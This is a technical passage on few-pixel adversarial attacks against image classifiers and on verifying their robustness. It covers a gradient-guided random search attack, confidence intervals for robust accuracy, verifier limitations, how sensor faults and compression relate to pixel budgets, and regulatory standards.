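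### Why a whole-pixel change defeats the gradient

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives how wrong a gradient can be about a single pixel. Suppose an attack changes a pixel's channels by the amounts v, and let g be the gradient of the margin for that pixel. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g·v. Let λ limit how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. After a fraction s of the full change, the slope of the margin can differ from its starting value by at most λs‖v‖². Adding up these differences from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

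|actual change − predicted change| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λC/2,

where C is the number of channels. The last step holds because no channel can change by more than 1.

For a colour pixel with λ = 0.4, the error can be as large as 0.6. If the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.5, the margin could instead rise by 0.1. If the attacker may change each channel by at most 8/255, a common limit in research on small changes to every pixel, the predicted fall shrinks about 32-fold to 0.016. The largest possible error shrinks about 1,000-fold to 0.0006, so the prediction is reliable.

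The bound assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. The study therefore also measured the errors by comparing predicted changes in the margin with actual ones. It ran a search on images set aside for this purpose, stopped it before step 1,000, and tried adding each unused pixel with the colour chosen using the gradient.

The predictions were poor for every network. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. It was also negative for sAT and sTRADES, where the gradient ranked the pixels in roughly the wrong order. This is direct evidence of gradient masking in the two networks that sparse-PGD had overrated. On two robust ImageNet networks, changes to the 0.1% of pixels with the most promising gradients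 should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

The signs of the gradient were more useful. They select one of the eight corners of the colour cube for a new pixel, and this was the best corner in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The gradient was also good at identifying which changed pixels could be dropped from the attack. On the four robust ImageNet networks, its ranking of pixels to remove had a correlation of about 0.64 with the true ranking, compared with at most 0.12 for its ranking of pixels to add.

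### Gradient-guided Random Search

The same study combines these findings in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the true margin falls, but it uses the gradient to decide which swaps to try.

The attack draws pixels at random with probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's score exceeds the average. A lower temperature T makes the draw follow the gradient more closely. GRS uses T = 4 for pixels to add, so it picks one with z = 2 about 1.6 times as often as an average one. For pixels to remove, where the gradient is more reliable, it uses T = 1, and the factor is 7.4. The signs of the gradient determine the corner colour of each new pixel. After rejecting a swap, the attack normally doesn't reuse the pixels from it until it has accepted another swap, which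 prevents it from repeatedly trying the same misleading candidates.

The study compared GRS with sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings. Thirteen use CIFAR-10, with 12 networks and one of them tested at two budgets, and five use ImageNet networks with 50 changed pixels. Every attack had 10,000 steps. In 17 settings, GRS at least matched the best single attack in sparse-AutoAttack, and it was either stronger than the whole combination or within one percentage point of it. Its advantage was statistically significant in eight settings. In the remaining setting it was significantly weaker. These are some of the results, as shares of images left unbroken:

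| Network | Pixel budget | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against small changes to every pixel | 20 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against changes of limited Euclidean length | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
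| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

GRS also needs less computation per step, three units of work compared with up to seven for sparse-AutoAttack. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the three attacks in sparse-AutoAttack when each of those ran on every image.

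Rejecting bad swaps mattered more than any other part of the design. Accepting every swap raised the share of images that GRS failed to break by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 settings, and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. The measurements suggest that the gradient should not help at all on sTRADES, but the share of unbroken images there was still 3.4 points lower with GRS than with Sparse-RS.

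### Why agreement between attacks proves little

Several attacks can leave nearly the same images unbroken because they all miss the same vulnerable ones. Their agreement is good evidence that few vulnerable images remain only if each attack misses images independently of the others. Ecologists make the same assumption when they estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches.

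The two versions of sparse-PGD fail this condition on the sAT network, where 75.4% of images withstood one version, 75.0% withstood the other, and 73.6% withstood both. The network classifies about 84.5% of unaltered images correctly, so about 7.7% of all images were broken by both versions, 1.4% by only the first, and 1.8% by only the second. If the versions failed independently, the vulnerable images that both missed would make up about 1.4 × 1.8/7.7, or 0.3%, of all images. Sparse-RS then broke another 38%. Both versions had missed these images because they relied on the same misleading gradients.

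Adding an attack of a different type makes shared failures less likely, but it does not show how many remain. Sparse-RS and GRS both depend on swaps that lower the margin, so, like CornerSearch, they can miss pixels that lower it only when changed together.

Two attacks can also leave almost the same percentage of images unbroken while breaking different images. On the sAT network, sparse-AutoAttack left 35.2% of 2,000 images unbroken and GRS left 34.8%. GRS broke 66 images that sparse-AutoAttack did not, and sparse-AutoAttack broke 58 that GRS did not, so only 31.9% survived both.

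The bounds were also still falling when the tests ended. An earlier version of GRS left 58.0% of images unbroken on sTRADES after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000. Running it twice from different random starting points lowered the unbroken share from 5.8% to 4.6% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with five changed pixels.

An attack's own results can show that it missed successful changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested an attack that limits the sum of all changes to an image. It succeeded on 63.5% of the images against an ImageNet transformer. When they also limited each value's change to 4/255, its success rate rose to 67.25%. Every change allowed under the stricter limits was allowed before, so the first test must have missed some that succeed. Testers can run the same check on few-pixel attacks, because any change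 to five pixels is also allowed under a limit of ten, but an attack that passes may still be weak.

Attack bounds can rank networks in the wrong order. In Zhong and Liu's tests, PGD0 left 61.1% of images unbroken on one of the networks trained against it, and 39.8% on a network trained against changes with a limited sum. Sparse-AutoAttack reversed the order, leaving 4.5% unbroken on the first network and 16.9% on the second.

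An attack still gives a guaranteed upper limit on robust accuracy. For sTRADES with 20 changed pixels, that limit is 55.3% on the 2,000 test images. Without a proof for any of the images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, the only guaranteed lower limit is zero.

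## What the estimates support in deployment

Robust accuracy lies between the share of images that a verifier proves robust and the share that the network classifies correctly under every known attack. Deng and colleagues give both counts for each network they tested with FocusBranch, a verifier that splits the few-pixel ball into smaller cases until it can prove each one. One of these networks, bfc1, is a fully connected MNIST classifier with 1,000 neurons. It classified 68 of 100 images correctly under every known attack of up to five pixels, and FocusBranch proved 47 of them robust. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 47% and 68%, with 21 images undecided. For bcv2, a convolutional MNIST network, both counts are 67, so robust accuracy on its images is exactly 67%.

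The verified share is 20 percentage points higher for bcv2 than for bfc1, but their intervals overlap, so bfc1 could be just as robust and merely harder to verify. A retrained network may likewise be easier to verify without being more robust. When Deng and colleagues retrained bfc1 against few-pixel changes to produce afc5, the verified share rose from 47% to 61%, but the attack bound rose only from 68% to 70%. Robust accuracy may therefore have risen by as much as 23 points or fallen by as much as 7.

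### Adding the sampling error

The interval so far describes only the tested images. To say something about other images of the same kind, a tester has to add the sampling error. A standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, due to Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of images, p is the observed share and z is 1.96. The lower limit comes from the verified share with the minus sign, and the upper limit from the attack bound with the plus sign. Applied to the counts of Deng and colleagues, the formula gives:

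| Network | Pixel budget | Images | Verified share | Attack bound | With sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfc1, MNIST | 5 | 100 | 47% | 68% | 38% to 76% |
| bcv2, MNIST | 5 | 100 | 67% | 67% | 57% to 75% |
| bcv7, Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 100 | 4% | 47% | 2% to 57% |
| bcv4, MNIST | 3 | 10 | 80% | 90% | 49% to 98% |
| bcv5, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 10 | 40% | 50% | 17% to 76% |

Sampling error is the largest source of error in an estimate from ten images. The CIFAR-10 result rests on four proofs and five images that survived the attacks, so the network could fail on a quarter of photographs or on most of them. The formula also assumes a random sample, but Deng and colleagues number the images from 0 to 9, which suggests that they are probably the first ten in the test set.

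Testing more images would narrow the interval but take more computing time. The 47 proofs for bfc1 took 192 seconds on average, and each of the 21 undecided images could take up to half an hour, for a total of up to about 13 hours on four graphics processors. A test with 1,000 images and the same share of each outcome would take more than five days and give an interval of 44% to 71%. Most of that width would come from the undecided images, which a larger sample does not resolve.

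The verified share can also change between runs. On afc5, with parallel processing switched off, FocusBranch verified 15 images in one run and 18 in another with the same settings. An older tool used for comparison verified 18 and then 12, which reversed the ranking of the two. Deng and colleagues attribute the variation to small differences in measured times, which affect how each tool plans its search. A later version of FocusBranch chose the same plan every time in their tests. A sound proof from any run remains valid, so a tester can combine the images verified in several runs, or by several tools, into one verified share.

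### The size of the verified cases

The networks in these tests have between 384 and 34,688 neurons, and the images are at most 32 by 32 pixels. VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, has about 13.6 million ReLUs, almost 400 times as many as the largest of these networks, and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels.

General verifiers can process larger networks if the set of allowed images is simpler. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest in which tools try to prove or refute given properties within a time limit. One benchmark uses VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, and its properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes of limited size to the whole image. The benchmark's developer selected the pixels at random in advance, so the subspaces are fixed. An attacker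 who can change only one pixel could still choose any of the 50,175 positions that a proof for a single pixel doesn't cover.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify unless you also know how many inputs can vary. Some image generators in the contest have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs can vary. A benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image vary, but each by at most 1/255. The benchmark's two networks have two or three layers, fewer than 80,000 parameters, and about 60% accuracy on unaltered images. Their developers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

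*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 test cases. The contest's file format can describe a union of boxes, so it can in principle express a few-pixel attack, but an attack on two pixels of an MNIST image would need 306,936 boxes. Exact verifiers for few-pixel attacks therefore remain limited to small classifiers. For larger images, an operator can use voting classifiers instead.

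### Which real changes fit the few-pixel ball

A proof that covers changes to five pixels applies to the image that enters the network. A camera fault, a sticker or a tampered file changes the image earlier, and it may go through several processing steps before it reaches the network.

A dead sensor pixel seems the closest match to a few-pixel attack. In most colour cameras, each sensor pixel measures only red, green or blue, and software fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. With the simplest method, one dead pixel can therefore affect up to nine pixels of the finished picture. If the network receives that picture at full size, five dead pixels may change far more pixels than a budget of five allows.

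Resizing an image before classification often makes a proof cover more than changes to the same number of original pixels. Suppose that software shrinks a 224 by 224 image to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. Changing one original pixel then changes one pixel of the smaller image by at most 1/49 of its range. A proof for five pixels of the smaller image therefore covers any change to five original pixels. It also covers much larger changes, because it allows each small pixel to change completely, and an attacker would have to alter 49 original pixels to turn one small pixel from black to white.

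The result depends on how the software shrinks the image. Some methods keep one pixel from each block of 49 and discard the rest, so a random dead pixel has no effect in 48 cases out of 49. But an attacker who knows which pixels are kept can change five of them and fully control five pixels at the network's input.

Compression can spread a change in one pixel to many others. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block as a sum of wave patterns with rounded strengths. Changing one pixel alters the strength of every pattern, so all 64 pixels in the block may differ after rounding and decoding. A certificate for five pixels therefore does not cover an attack that changes even one pixel before compression.

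The same distinction applies to transmission faults. In an uncompressed greyscale image, one wrong bit changes one pixel by up to half of its range. In a JPEG file, one wrong bit may cause the decoder to misread everything up to the next marker, which can damage a large part of the image.

Stickers cover connected areas, and the pixel budgets of exact verifiers are too small for most of them. A budget of six pixels covers a 2 by 3 sticker, which would measure about 5 by 7 centimetres on a stop sign 75 centimetres wide that fills a 32 by 32 image. In the best-known physical test, which Deng and colleagues cite as evidence of the threat, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put larger black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier misread it as the sign the researchers had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The attack worked across different distances and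 angles, but its stickers exceed the budgets in the table above.

Digital tampering fits the definition exactly if the attacker alters the image just before it enters the network, but someone with that access can usually change every pixel. The five-pixel limit makes sense only if something restricts the attacker, such as a defect that allows only a few memory values to be overwritten, or a check that would detect larger changes. Even a few bright, isolated dots may be noticeable on a small image.

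In video, a dead pixel stays at the same position while the scene moves behind it, so it may be harmless in one frame and harmful in the next. A system that combines predictions from many frames can tolerate some errors, but proofs for single frames do not show how many frames will fail together. Verification is also too slow to prove each frame as it arrives. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames. At 192 seconds per frame, the average for successful proofs on bfc1, proving them all would take about 240 days.

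The attacks and proofs in the earlier sections deal with changes to stored images, so they provide no failure rates for real cameras. An operator worried about sensor faults could record how the faults change the network's input, count the affected pixels and compare that count with the certified budget.

### Violations that an expert would accept

A verifier counts any change of prediction as a failure, even when the altered image has become ambiguous. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN, which won the verification contest in 2025 and 2026, on six small networks and about 1,000 images per dataset. They allowed every pixel to change by at most 0.03 or 0.05.

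The study could not ask an expert about thousands of images, so it used nine other classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. It accepted a label if about 30% of these classifiers chose it, and counted a violation as a false positive if the tested network's new prediction was among the accepted labels. For example, a network might change its answer from 0 to 6 on a digit that resembles both.

Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. These figures match their counts for one network per dataset at a limit of 0.03. Across all their networks and limits, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10. After they checked the results for those two networks by eye, their corrected counts were 79 false positives among 695 violations on MNIST (11.4%) and 35 among 615 on CIFAR-10 (5.7%). The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which these counts do not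 support.

They then set the verifier to ignore any label that the other classifiers accepted for the original image. On the MNIST network checked by eye, this lowered the false-positive rate to 3.2% and raised the number of images proved robust from 294 to 307. Most violations were therefore real errors, and for some of the others the verifier could find a clearer error on the same image.

This study has no comparable rate for few-pixel changes. Changing five pixels can sometimes alter the meaning of a small digit, for instance by closing a gap in a thin stroke. Known attacks broke 31 of the 99 images that bfc1 had classified correctly. As a rough illustration, if an expert found 11% of those violations acceptable, the upper end of the interval would rise from 68% to about 71%, a small correction compared with the 21 undecided images.

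### From test images to future inputs

The proofs cover only images that differ from particular test images in a few pixels. A new photograph of the same object usually differs from every test image in hundreds of pixels, so the proofs don't cover it. Even shifting a handwritten test image by one pixel changes too many pixels for the proofs to apply.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that designers want to know whether a network is robust around every relevant input. Nobody can formally define the set of relevant inputs, so designers use a test set as an estimate. This gives no guarantee for unseen inputs, but it helps designers compare networks. The comparison is most reliable when the verifier reaches a result for every image, because undecided images can favour the network that is easier to verify.

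The sampling interval holds for future inputs only if they resemble the test set. It does not cover a new camera, different lighting or objects missing from the test set. A faster verifier allows a larger and more varied test set. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verified groups of similar images together, which cut the total time by a factor of 2.3 on average. Their method applies to small changes to every pixel, and their tests do not show whether it would help with few-pixel attacks.

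A certificate for each new input would avoid this problem. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues describe networks built so that the Lipschitz constant L of their scores is known. If changes are measured by Euclidean length, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

margin / (L√2)

from the image. The network computes the margin anyway, so the certificate takes almost no extra time.

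These certificates can cover few-pixel attacks, but only with a large margin. Changing five greyscale pixels from black to white moves an image by √5, or about 2.24. With L = 1, the margin must therefore exceed 2.24 × √2, or about 3.16. The same certificate would cover changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.08, which moves the image the same distance. The network therefore has to withstand both kinds of change, even if the operator cares only about the first.

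Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate can hold for a wrong answer as well as a right one. The labels on test images show which answers are wrong, but in operation a stable wrong answer looks the same as a stable right one.

### From exact arithmetic to running code

Proofs usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store rounded numbers, and the order of operations can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 from the sum gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors and programs add a neuron's terms in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on each.

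Rounding errors matter when the margin is close to zero. FocusBranch counts a case as proved when its computed lower bound on the margin is above zero, however small it is. A prediction with a margin of 0.00001 might hold in exact arithmetic but change on the operator's hardware. The verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors.

The organisers of the verification contest changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier contests accepted altered images that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The new rules require the altered image to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the outputs violate the property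 only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the result cannot refute another tool's proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the contest reproducible but does not solve the underlying problem, because the reference program also rounds. The developers of PyRAT, a competing tool, say that its analysis on ordinary processors accounts for rounding. With other tools, an operator can require a proved margin larger than any plausible rounding error. A threshold of 0.0001 would match the contest's tolerance, but the right value depends on the network and hardware. Raising the threshold may lower the verified share.

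Programming errors can cause larger failures than rounding. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA reported some images as verified even though known attacks within the budget changed their predictions. The method is sound, but its few-pixel code is written for inputs between 0 and 1, and many networks receive standardised values instead. For MNIST, people commonly subtract 0.13 from each pixel and divide by 0.31, which gives inputs from about −0.4 to 2.8. The program therefore searched the wrong set of images.

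The word "verified" also means different things in different tools. SobolBox, another tool in the contest, can report that a property holds after testing many sampled inputs, and its developer describes such results as unsound. For some large networks, NNV uses conformal inference, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An operator should find out which method produced a result and run strong attacks on the "verified" images, because one successful attack within the budget exposes an error.

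### From the network to the product

The verified network may differ from the one in the product. Manufacturers often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, or convert a network to run on a particular chip. A proof for the original weights does not automatically apply to the new ones.

Researchers also simplify networks so that verifiers can handle them. Kaulen and colleagues describe a database system that uses a tree of small networks, in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this selection step, so the benchmark's developers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The developers of the transformer benchmark changed the type of normalisation and used fewer layers. These changes are reasonable for a contest, but the resulting proofs do not apply to the original designs.

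The consequences of a classifier error depend on the rest of the product. If a warning light depends on several sensors, a misread image may cause no harm. A fault in the software that crops the picture can also cause a failure that a proof about the classifier doesn't cover. Verification can include some preprocessing steps as part of the network. Subtracting a constant and averaging blocks of pixels are linear operations, which verifiers already handle. JPEG compression is much harder to include because it involves rounding.

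### Rules and standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It also requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks that use altered inputs to make a model err. It does not prescribe formal verification, a pixel budget or a minimum robust accuracy. A provider could include a few-pixel proof in its evidence, but the proof would address only one of many possible attacks.

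These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as some forms of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Aircraft and road vehicles mostly remain under their own safety laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

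ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard, explains how to choose and use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. One of its criteria is stability, meaning that the output stays within set limits over a defined range of inputs. Local robustness on a few-pixel ball is a stability property. The standard leaves the user to define the input range and justify it for the application, which is the hardest part for few-pixel attacks.

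The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA expects developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to test whether the trained model remains stable. It also expects them to check that the model keeps its properties after conversion to the form that runs on the aircraft's hardware, which most research on few-pixel attacks does not do. Formal methods could provide some of this evidence.

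Aerospace engineers have proposed properties that resemble attacks on a fixed subspace. Collins Aerospace contributed networks to the verification contest. These networks have 400 to 800 inputs and estimate how long a mechanical component will last from a series of sensor readings. Each robustness property allows 2 to 16 inputs to change by 5% to 40%. These limits are easier to connect to a faulty sensor than a pixel that may take any value is. But each property fixes which inputs may change, and there are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 16 inputs out of 400, so proving a few properties does not cover every combination.

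### Partial evidence and false assurance

These certificates are most useful for testing a definite claim about a component. Suppose a greyscale sensor sends uncompressed 28 by 28 images directly to a network, and engineers can show that at most three pixels will fail between inspections. A three-pixel proof then covers every position and value the failed pixels could take, which no random test could do. For bcv2, FocusBranch settled all 84 images on which three-pixel attacks had failed, in less than nine seconds each on average.

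The certificates also help engineers check updates. An engineer can verify the old and new versions of a network on the same images. If an image was proved robust before the update and an attack succeeds on it afterwards, the network has definitely lost robustness at that image, and the altered image is a counterexample. This conclusion needs no assumption about future inputs.

A single percentage is easier to misuse. Reading a robust accuracy of 67% as a 33% failure rate when pixels are faulty overstates the risk, because most random faults will miss the harmful combinations. The percentage can also understate the risk from an attacker who can wait for a vulnerable image. If each image independently has a 67% chance of being robust, the chance that ten images are all robust is only about 2%, so an attacker who sees ten images can almost always find one to exploit.

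A company that selects for the highest verified share may also choose a small network because it is easy to verify, even if a larger one is more accurate and withstands more realistic changes. Afzal and colleagues raise the related concern that verifiers may reject networks that experts would trust. The opposite error, trusting a network too much, is more dangerous in a safety case, where people may treat a proof about five pixels as support for claims about stickers, weather or new cameras that it does not cover.

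A defensible report of the bfc1 result would state that, with up to five changed pixels at the network's input, FocusBranch proved 47 of 100 test images robust and known attacks broke 31. Of the rest, the network misclassified one without any attack, and 21 remained undecided. The report would also identify the exact network, preprocessing, arithmetic and verifier version. An operator could then check these details against the product and see that a change that defeats the classifier is already known for nearly a third of the images.
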